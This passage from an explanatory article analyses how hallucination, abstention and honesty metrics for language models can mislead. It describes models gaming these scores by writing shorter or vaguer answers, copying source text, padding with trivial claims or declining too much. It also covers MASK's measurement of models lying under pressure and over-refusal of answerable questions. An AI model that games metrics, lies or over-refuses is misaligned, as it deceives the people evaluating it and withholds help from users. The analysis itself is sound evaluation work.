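The GPT-5.2 comparison also includes GPT-5 Thinking, which got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. In the original GPT-5 chart, the same model's rates were 4.5% and 4.8%. The GPT-5.2 comparison shows a lower claim-level rate but a higher response-level rate, so the evaluations must have differed in their prompts, their grading or the way they split answers into claims. A trend line should therefore not combine numbers from different cards.

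The April 2026 comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 has the widest gap between the two measures. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", while its responses contained an error 3% less often. Taken literally, the first figure is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so it probably means 23% fewer wrong claims. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. That is plausible, but a ceiling effect could also contribute. If 10% of claims were wrong and each answer made 40 claims, 98.5% of responses would contain an error. Cutting the claim-level error rate by 23% while keeping 40 claims per answer would lower that to 95.9%, a fall of less than 3%.

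The prompts for this comparison came from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that selecting cases where older models failed should give any new model a small advantage.

### Fewer errors and shorter answers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) measures both rates on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations with user-flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access finds the errors, so the usual problems with LLM judges apply. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. For the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the reduction was over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% on the other two sets.

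OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), used the response-level rate for the medical, legal and financial questions. Responses with an error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna. The update was also designed to make answers more direct and leave out unhelpful detail, which would lower a response-level rate by itself.

HealthBench gives a rough idea of how much shorter the answers became and whether they lost content. It grades answers to health questions against criteria written for each question, so answers lose credit for omitting important points. The scores below are OpenAI's, before any adjustment for length. In all four comparisons, OpenAI also reports fewer factual errors in its separate hallucination tests.

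| | Mean length in characters | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1,922 to 1,514 | 50.9 to 52.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 1,764 to 1,760 | 55.6 to 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 1,764 to 977 | 55.6 to 47.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | 1,930 to 1,255 | 55.4 to 50.0 |

In the August update, answers were 21% shorter and scored slightly higher. If the medical, legal and financial answers shrank by a similar amount, the shorter length accounts for little of the 68% reduction, because making 21% fewer claims at the same claim-level rate can lower the response-level rate by at most about 21%.

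The last two rows are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna make substantially fewer factual errors than their predecessors. It also attributes their lower HealthBench scores to much shorter answers, which cover fewer rubric details. Some of the reduction could therefore come from saying less, as with captions. GPT-6 Astra's answers stayed the same length, at least on HealthBench, so its improvement is more convincing.

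A claim-level rate would help separate these explanations, but the hallucination tests in the GPT-6 card instead measure the share of responses with any error and how often the model repeats the specific error a user flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used the same two measures. GPT-5.6 Sol improved only slightly over GPT-5.5 in the share of responses with errors, but it repeated flagged errors significantly less often. Adding unrelated claims doesn't raise the repeat rate, but a model can lower it by avoiding the topic.

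A reported fall in "hallucinated claims" is ambiguous without a denominator. According to DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant*, that model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in user-flagged conversations. Its answers were also about 30% shorter. If these figures describe the share of claims that are wrong, length has no direct effect on them. If they count wrong claims per answer, wrong claims per word fell by only about 32% on the first set and 10% on the second, assuming answers shrank equally on both.

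### Training for factual precision

When developers use factual precision as a training reward, a model can increase its reward by writing less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that in many earlier studies, optimising for precision tended to produce shorter and less detailed responses. A model can also increase its reward by making vaguer claims. "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in the 1930s" and "The Golden Gate Bridge opened on 27 May 1937" each count as one supported claim about the opening date, but the vague version is much harder to get wrong.

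Rewarding the number of supported claims creates a different loophole. The paper warns that a model could then write a detailed, accurate response with little or no relevance to the question. A reward therefore has to account for relevance as well as precision and detail.

Adding trivial claims is another way to exploit both metrics. If answer A from the earlier example added ten statements nobody would dispute, such as "Marie Curie was a person", its precision would rise from 90% to 95% and its F1@50 from 0.30 to 0.54. The one false claim would remain, so the response-level rate would not change. F1@K is meant to discourage answers that say too little, but it rewards padding far more than plain precision does.

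One remedy is to decide which facts matter before seeing the answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training method that prepares a factual checklist for each question in advance. The method also rewards general answer quality and penalizes long or redundant text. HealthBench's rubrics work similarly for evaluation, and OpenAI also deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters. But a checklist gives no credit for a useful fact that its author didn't think of, so evaluators still need to check the remaining claims for errors.

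### Copying in summaries

A summary can avoid unsupported claims without being short or vague by copying sentences from the document. Suppose an article says, "The council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close the library in March." A system that repeats this sentence can't contradict it, but one that condenses it to "The library will close next month after a council vote" risks an error, because the claim is wrong if the vote was in January.

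*FEQA* (2020) found that summarisation systems that copied whole sentences were largely faithful, and that factual errors became more frequent as sentences reworded or combined more of the source. A mitigation method can therefore raise a faithfulness score just by making the model copy more.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) controlled for how much a system copies from its source. They measured a control's faithfulness at different levels of abstractiveness to get a trade-off curve, then compared each system with the point on the curve where the control was equally abstractive. This is like matching captions on recall, except that the systems are matched on the amount of copying.

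Neither the baseline nor several recently proposed methods for improving faithfulness consistently beat the control. Ladhak and colleagues got a better result by training a selector to choose the most faithful and abstractive summary for each document. On two datasets, human evaluators rated the selected summaries as more faithful than the baseline's, even though they were also more abstractive.

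Copying is sometimes appropriate, since someone summarising a contract may want the exact wording. But a model has to combine information to reduce a 20-page report to a paragraph, and a faithfulness score from mostly copied summaries is weak evidence of how well it will do that.

### The Vectara leaderboard

The best-known public ranking for summaries comes from Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software. Models summarise a fixed set of articles, and Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, checks each summary against its article. Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* reports that the current version expanded the set from 1,000 articles to over 7,700. The articles range from 50 to 24,000 words, and the May 2026 leaderboard used HHEM 2.3, according to DEV.co.

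The leaderboard reports each model's hallucination rate, answer rate (the share of articles it properly summarised) and average summary length in words. Vectara explains that the hallucination rate covers only the articles a model summarised, so a model could lower it by refusing difficult ones. Readers could detect this from the lower answer rate.

An older edition of the leaderboard, from August 2025, illustrates how the columns work together. Vectara listed these results among others:

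| | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 99.8% | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 100.0% | 65.2 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 100.0% | 79.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73.2 |

Kimi K2's rate excludes more than a tenth of the articles. If the model had summarised those and hallucinated in 10% of them, its overall rate would have been about 2.0%, nearly double the published figure. Finix had the lowest rate and the longest summaries of the four, so brevity doesn't explain its lead. But with about 1,000 articles, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about one summary, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance.

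The leaderboard does not report how much of each summary is copied from the article. Its prompt asks for a "concise and factual summary", and a model that returned the first three sentences of every article would have a 100% answer rate, an ordinary summary length and a hallucination rate close to zero. Reporting the overlap between each summary and its article would reveal this copying.

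## How the treatment of "I don't know" decides the ranking

A model can lower its hallucination rate on a question-answering test by saying "I don't know", just as it can on Vectara's leaderboard by declining to summarize difficult articles. This avoids errors but also withholds some answers that would have been right. Metrics weight these two effects differently, so the ranking of models often depends on which metric the evaluator chose.

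### When it pays to guess

Let c, i and a be the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. The last column of the table gives the break-even confidence. If the chance of being right is higher than this, answering improves the expected score, and otherwise abstaining is at least as good.

| Metric | Formula | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / all questions | 0% |
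| Errors per question | i / all questions | None: guessing never helps |
| Errors per attempt | i / (c + i) | The share of attempts that are correct so far |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + a) | Half the current F-score |
| Net score | (c − i) / all questions | 50% |
| AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate | i / all questions not answered correctly | None: guessing never helps |

Accuracy gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct. As with ordinary F1, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. At an F-score of 20%, a guess with an 11% chance of being right is therefore worthwhile.

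The last two metrics come from a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the benchmark's hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. This is meant to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. However, the rate can rise when a model learns more, even if it makes no additional errors. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 10/30, or 33%.

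The net score can be generalised by changing the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

p > L / (1 + L)

An evaluator who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above t should therefore set the penalty L to t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

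### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 has two parts.

The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. A model can't work out some facts from patterns in that text, such as the birthday of a person mentioned in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline these questions instead of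 guessing.

When a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, some answer always has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used on popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench's grading scale may still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much if the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

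Their example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are their figures, and the others are calculated from the formulas.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 16.0% | **20.6%** |
| Wrong | **20.8%** | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Errors per attempt | **56.5%** | 78.9% |
| F-score | **23.4%** | 20.9% |
| Net score | **−4.8** | −56.2 |
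| Hallucination rate as in AA-Omniscience | **24.8%** | 96.7% |

o4-mini leads only on accuracy. Someone would have to consider a wrong answer less than about 8% as bad as a correct answer is good to prefer it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives somewhat different figures for the same pair, with accuracies of 22% and 24% and error rates of 26% and 75%, but the pattern is the same.

GPT-5-mini's accuracy is lower because it declines to answer more often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by more than a third to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, and its F-score fell from 23.4% to 22.0%. This fits the break-even rule, because 9% is below 11.7%, half the original F-score.

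### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, which give the model the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Co-author Santosh Vempala calls the general aim behavioural calibration in a recorded talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

They tested the idea with a simple mitigation method. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. These are the results when the question did not mention scoring. The wrong answers and F-scores are calculated from the published accuracies and net scores.

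| | Accuracy | Wrong answers | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 72% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 51% → 54% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 50% → 48% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 44% → 44% | 7 → 14 |

The same method looks harmful on accuracy, helpful on net score and mixed on the F-score. Most of the answers it removed were wrong, so it was reasonably good at choosing what to withhold.

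With an open rubric and a stated penalty of 1, the method raised all four models' net scores by 3 to 12 points. However, for two of them, stating the penalty without the consistency check worked about as well as the check alone. Stating the penalty raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 7 to 14, while the check raised them to 21 and 14. For GPT-5, stating the penalty produced a little over half of the check's gain.

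Kalai and colleagues also report that the mitigation improves accuracy by 1 to 2 points under an open rubric with no penalty. But in that condition they replaced the abstaining method with one that has the model pick the better of its two answers. The result shows that a second answer is useful, but it doesn't show that an abstaining method can improve accuracy.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the mitigation scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the stakes therefore doesn't ensure that it responds to them correctly.

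### Objections to the argument

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that the idea is not new. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalties are not new, and cite C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Their main addition is to state the penalty in the question, which is possible because the system being tested can read it.

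They themselves raise a more serious objection, that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A test without one is closer to everyday use, and a model that adjusts well to explicit penalties may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary medical question. Three categories also can't adequately represent hedged answers such as "I'd guess 1987, but I'm not sure".

The evidence for the causal claim is also indirect. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting this method, but not how often developers have rejected such methods for that reason. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, even though most benchmarks still reward guessing. The incentive exists, but how much it contributes to hallucination is unknown.

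### Different leaders on one benchmark

AA-Omniscience reports accuracy, net score and hallucination rate together, so it shows how much the choice of metric matters for leading models. Its prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly, but doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers.

The launch results come from Jackson and colleagues and from Artificial Analysis' announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The later leaders come from *AA-Omniscience* as it stood in April 2026, its September edition, and the current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

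| | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8) | Grok 4 (39%) | Claude 4.5 Haiku (26%) |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) | GPT-5.5 (57%) | Grok 4.20 (17%) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (44) | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | MiniCPM5-1B (1%) |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) | Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) | Gemini 4 Carbon (4%) |

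The December scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

The model with the lowest hallucination rate can be a poor source of facts. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly, and its hallucination rate implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly. MiniCPM5-1B has about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and probably got its 1% hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question it didn't know. A model with 1.7 billion parameters ranked third on this metric in December.

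GPT-5 (high) matched Grok 4's accuracy of 39% at launch but had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and about 31% wrongly. GPT-5 would rank above Claude only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about a sixth of the credit for a correct one.

A model that declined every question would have had a net score of 0 and ranked 4th of 36 at launch, mainly because most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. By December, leading scores were above 60, so declining everything would no longer be competitive on net score, though it would still get a perfect hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the launch ranking and note that no model came close to declining everything, since the most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could reduce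 the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point, which would lower the break-even confidence from 50% to 33%. A model that declined everything would still score 0, but one that answered everything with 50% accuracy would score 25 instead of 0.

### Fewer errors with a higher hallucination rate

The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score. Dividing it by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the hallucination rate.

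Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% − 67%, or 12%, of all questions wrong. It failed to answer 21% of questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be from about 51% to 63%. The same calculation for Claude 4.1 Opus at launch gives 49%, close to the 48% that Artificial Analysis published.

| | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
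|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36% | 4.8 | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | 61% | 37 | 24% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

The figures for Claude Opus 5 are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in August. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 answered about the same share of questions wrongly. Fable 5.1 answered 6 percentage points more of the questions correctly, yet its hallucination rate was 11 points higher, because that rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, and Fable 5.1 had fewer of those questions.

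Claude Fable 5.2 likewise has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, even though it gave wrong answers to 12% of a harder set of questions and Opus gave wrong answers to 31% of an easier one. Someone who asks both models similar questions would get far fewer false answers from Fable 5.2. The hallucination rate is still useful because it shows how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, which for Fable 5.2 is 57% of the time. It is not the share of the model's answers that are false. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 57% and hallucination rate of about 86% can add up to more than 100% because accuracy is a share of all questions, while the hallucination rate is a share of only those the model didn't answer correctly.

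Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4% means that at most 4% of all its answers were wrong, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Settings of Fable 5.2 took the top three places in the net-score ranking, and the third scored 64, so Carbon's accuracy can't have been much above 66%. If its accuracy was 66%, Carbon is the better choice for anyone who considers a wrong answer at least 1.2 times as bad as a correct answer is good. If its accuracy was 50%, that threshold rises to about 2.9 times.

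These conversions require the underlying counts or enough metrics to recover them. OpenAI's hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that the rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on the launch page and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI attributed changes in its launch figures to corrections and said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the model's system card gives barely any details of the test and omits the number of items. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is larger than chance alone would produce.

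### Mitigation by abstaining

Prompts and training that encourage abstention can reduce errors even when the model has no idea which of its answers are wrong. Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, compared several prompting methods, including one that adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model doesn't know the answer. These are their results for Llama 3.1 (8B) on MedHallu, a set of medical questions:

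| | Original model | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22.0% | 15.3% |
| Wrong | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Declined | 10.7% | 37.3% |
| Errors per attempt | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| F-score | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| Net score | −45.3 | −32.0 |

The instruction cut wrong answers by 20 percentage points and raised the net score by 13 points. But the share of attempted answers that were wrong stayed the same, so the model was no more likely to withhold a wrong answer than a right one. Deleting 30% of the original answers at random would have worked equally well. The sample is only a few hundred questions, so a slight tendency to withhold more of the wrong answers could have gone undetected.

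Whenever a model's net score is negative, deleting its answers at random moves the score closer to zero. A higher net score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise what it doesn't know. Errors per attempt are a better check, since random deletion leaves them unchanged on average.

Siddiqui and colleagues judge their own method by the F-score, and it sometimes has the opposite problem. The method trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of numerical inputs placed before the question, to discourage hallucinated answers and encourage abstention without losing correct answers. It had the highest F-score in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset. With Llama on SimpleQA, however, the F-score rose from 6.8% to 7.4% while wrong answers also rose, from 90.7% to 92.0%, and abstentions fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they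 illustrate how a method meant to reduce hallucination can get a higher F-score by abstaining less. When the F-score is 6.8%, an additional answer raises the expected score if it has more than a 3.4% chance of being right.

### Over-refusal and TruthfulQA's two scores

Over-refusal means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly. Errors per question and AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate don't penalise it, and a test of only unanswerable questions can't detect it. To measure it, an evaluator needs answerable questions and a record of which ones the model got right before the mitigation. The consistency check in Kalai and colleagues' experiment cut the number of correct answers by 8% for Claude Opus 4.5, 14% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and 27% for Grok 4. Users who can easily check an answer might consider Grok 4's loss too large, even though its net score rose by 19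 points.

This problem is older than the current benchmarks. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. A model that gave this reply to every question would score 100% on truthfulness. The benchmark therefore also reports the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, and the same model would score 0% on that measure.

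When Siddiqui and colleagues' TruthfulQA results are regrouped this way, the two scores move in opposite directions. With Llama, the "I don't know" instruction raised the share of answers that weren't hallucinated, which is roughly the truthful score, from 23.5% to 26.7%, but lowered the share that gave the correct information from 22.1% to 20.7%. On 217 questions, that is 7 more answers without hallucinations and 3 fewer with the correct information. Neither change is large enough to be reliable, but a paper could report either as its headline result.

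Safety refusals raise a separate problem, because they don't indicate whether a model knows the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 with a fallback that could pass safety-flagged questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's general index, mostly on scientific questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The scores with fallback answers reflect what a user of the combined system receives, while the others show how often Fable 5 itself answers correctly. Neither set counts a safety refusal as an "I don't know" answer.

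### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve describes a model at every level of caution, whereas all the metrics above describe it at only one. Coverage is the share of questions the model attempts, and risk is the share of those attempts that are wrong. To draw the curve, an evaluator requires the model to answer every question and rate its confidence in each answer, then sorts the answers by confidence. Keeping only the most confident 10% gives one point on the curve, keeping 20% gives the next, and so on up to full coverage.

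Suppose a model answers 100 questions in five groups of 20, and its chances of being right in the groups are 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%. If it knows these chances, it can choose how many groups to attempt:

| Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Risk | F-score | Net score | Hallucination rate as in AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1 | **5.0%** | 31.7% | 18 | **1.2%** |
| 40% | 35 | 5 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 30 | 7.7% |
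| 60% | 47 | 13 | 21.7% | 58.8% | **34** | 24.5% |
| 80% | 53 | 27 | 33.8% | **58.9%** | 26 | 57.4% |
| 100% | **55** | 45 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 10 | 100.0% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. A developer tuning it for accuracy would make it answer every question, one tuning for net score would have it answer 60% of them, and one tuning for hallucination rate would have it answer as few as possible. On a leaderboard, these three versions could look like different models with very different reliability.

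The curve helps separate a change in caution from a real improvement. A method that only makes the model abstain more moves it to another point on the same curve. If a method lowers risk at the same coverage, the model's answers are more accurate overall or it is better at withholding the wrong ones. Random abstention gives a flat line, because it reduces coverage without reducing risk. The "I don't know" instruction on MedHallu had the same effect, with coverage falling from 89% to 63% while risk stayed at about 75%. The consistency check lowered both for GPT-5, taking coverage from 93% to 56% and risk from about 47% to 25%. Comparing that 25% with the risk on GPT-5's original curve at 56% coverage would show whether the check adds anything to GPT-5's own confidence estimates.

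The SimpleQA comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini has the same gap. When told to guess, both models attempted almost every question and did about equally badly, getting about 78% and 80% wrong. By default, GPT-5-mini answered only 37% of questions and got 56.5% of those wrong. o4-mini rarely abstained under either prompt, so it isn't clear how well it would do if it withheld the 63% of answers it was least confident in. The results show that GPT-5-mini abstains more by default, but not that it is better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

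Drawing a full curve requires a confidence for each answer. If a model doesn't expose useful probabilities, an evaluator can ask it to state its confidence or repeat the test with different penalties in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues' penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 can provide four points on the curve. Repeating the test measures how the model's behavior changes with the penalty, but the results also depend on how well the model follows the instruction.

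Calibration error, which measures how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy, is not a substitute for a risk–coverage curve. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%. A risk–coverage curve, which uses only the order of the confidences, would show a risk of 100% at every level of coverage for the first model and 0% for the second.

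## How honesty and reasoning-faithfulness scores depend on what is counted

A model that declines questions it can't answer makes fewer errors, but a factual test can't show what it does when it can answer correctly and has a reason to say something else. A lie contradicts the model's own belief, so a measure of honesty has to compare its statements with its beliefs, not only with the facts.

Some papers still measure honesty with a factual test. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) scores honesty on TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, and never establishes what the model believes. The score can also be above zero when no answer is both truthful and informative. If half of a model's answers are "I have no comment" and the other half are informative falsehoods, both shares are 50% and the score is 25%.

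### How MASK identifies a lie

MASK, which Ren and colleagues released in March 2025, has 1,500 examples, 500 of them held back from the public. Each one goes through these steps:

1. The example starts from a proposition with more than one possible value, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". The true rate was 11.4%.
2. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state the wrong value. It might ask for a speech on behalf of a politician who says that poverty has almost vanished.
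3. Separately, neutral prompts ask the model about the same proposition three times. Yes/no propositions also get two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and otherwise the model has "no belief".
4. An LLM judge records which value each response commits to. A phrase like "some people say" doesn't commit to any.
5. A program compares the statement with the belief. If they match, the model was honest, and if they differ, it lied. A refusal or a vague reply counts as evasion.

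MASK scores accuracy separately by comparing the model's belief with the true value. It skips the belief questions in examples where the prompt supplies the facts.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and reached the same final verdict as the automated pipeline in 86.4% of them. With that much disagreement, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

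### Not lying and being honest

The benchmark's main honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie. Its full results also list the share in which the model is explicitly honest. The table shows six of the 32 models. The evasion column, the "share not lying" column and the last column are calculated from the published figures. The last column leaves out evasion and missing beliefs.

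| | Honest | Lies | Evasive or no belief | Share not lying | Honest, as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | **47.6%** | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | **64%** |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.1% | 43.5% | 29.4% | 56.5% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |
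| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | **13.1%** | 73.0% | **86.9%** | 51% |

These models are old, so the figures are more useful for comparing the metrics than for choosing a model today. Llama 3.2 1B ranks first of the 32 models by how often it did not lie and last by how often it was honest. Its beliefs matched the facts in only 23.0% of examples, so it probably often had no stable belief to contradict.

Llama 3.1 405B is a better example of evasion, because its beliefs were right 72.1% of the time. It lied about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but was honest less than half as often. It was honest as often as GPT-4o but lied much less.

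The two scores differ only in how much credit they give for evasion. An evasive reply counts the same as an honest one in share not lying, and the same as a lie in share honest. With partial credit, Llama 3.2 1B would rank above Claude 3.7 Sonnet only if an evasive reply or a missing belief received more than about 71% of the credit for an honest answer.

There is a philosophical case for partial credit. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that honesty comes in degrees, depending on how cooperative a statement is, and that deliberate obscurity counts against a speaker. On that view, a vague reply meant to leave the reader guessing deserves less credit than an open refusal to write a false press release. MASK's published figures combine both with cases where the model has no consistent belief, so readers can't use them to score the two replies differently.

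The treatment of missing beliefs also affects one of the paper's main findings. Ren and colleagues report that models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). But small models have fewer consistent beliefs, and a model without a belief can't lie on this definition. When they left out those examples, the correlation with honesty weakened but stayed negative. For the Llama models in the table, going from 1B to 70B parameters lowers the share not lying from 86.9% to 56.5% but nearly doubles the share honest.

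Ren and colleagues tested two methods for making models lie less. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful improved Llama-2-7B's score by 12.2% and Llama-2-13B's by 8.8%. Training adapters to shift the model's internal activations towards those it has under an honesty prompt improved the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. The scores measure the share of responses that were not lies, so it is unclear how many lies became honest statements and how many became evasions.

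Lying rates also depend on how many times the test is repeated. If a model counts as lying on an example when it lies in any of ten attempts, Llama 3.2 1B's rate rises from 13.1% to 35.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%, which narrows the gap between them from 13.5 to 6.3 percentage points. If every attempt at every example had an independent 13.1% chance of a lie, Llama's rate would be about 75%, so its lies must cluster on certain prompts.

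### Prudence and over-conservativeness

An earlier line of work used "honesty" for something closer to knowing when to decline. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) compares a model's answers before and after training and defines two scores:

- The prudence score covers questions that the model failed to answer correctly both before and after training. It is the share of them that the trained model declines.
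- The over-conservativeness score covers questions that the model answered correctly before training. It is the share of them that the trained model now declines.

The combined honesty score is

honesty = ½ [prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness)]

Suppose a model originally gets 50 of 100 questions right. After training, it declines to answer 10 of those 50. Of the other 50, it declines 35 and still gets 15 wrong. Its prudence is 70%, its over-conservativeness is 20%, and its honesty score is 75%.

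Like balanced accuracy, this score gives 50% to a model that declines everything, one that never declines, and, on average, one that declines at random. A method therefore can't raise the score just by making a model more cautious. However, a correct answer before training counts as proof of knowledge, even if it was a lucky guess. The score also doesn't test models under pressure to lie, so a model could score well and still write falsehoods on request.

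### Does the reasoning mention the hint?

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Here, "faithful" means that the reasoning describes what actually led to the answer, not that it agrees with an input document. This matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to check on the model.
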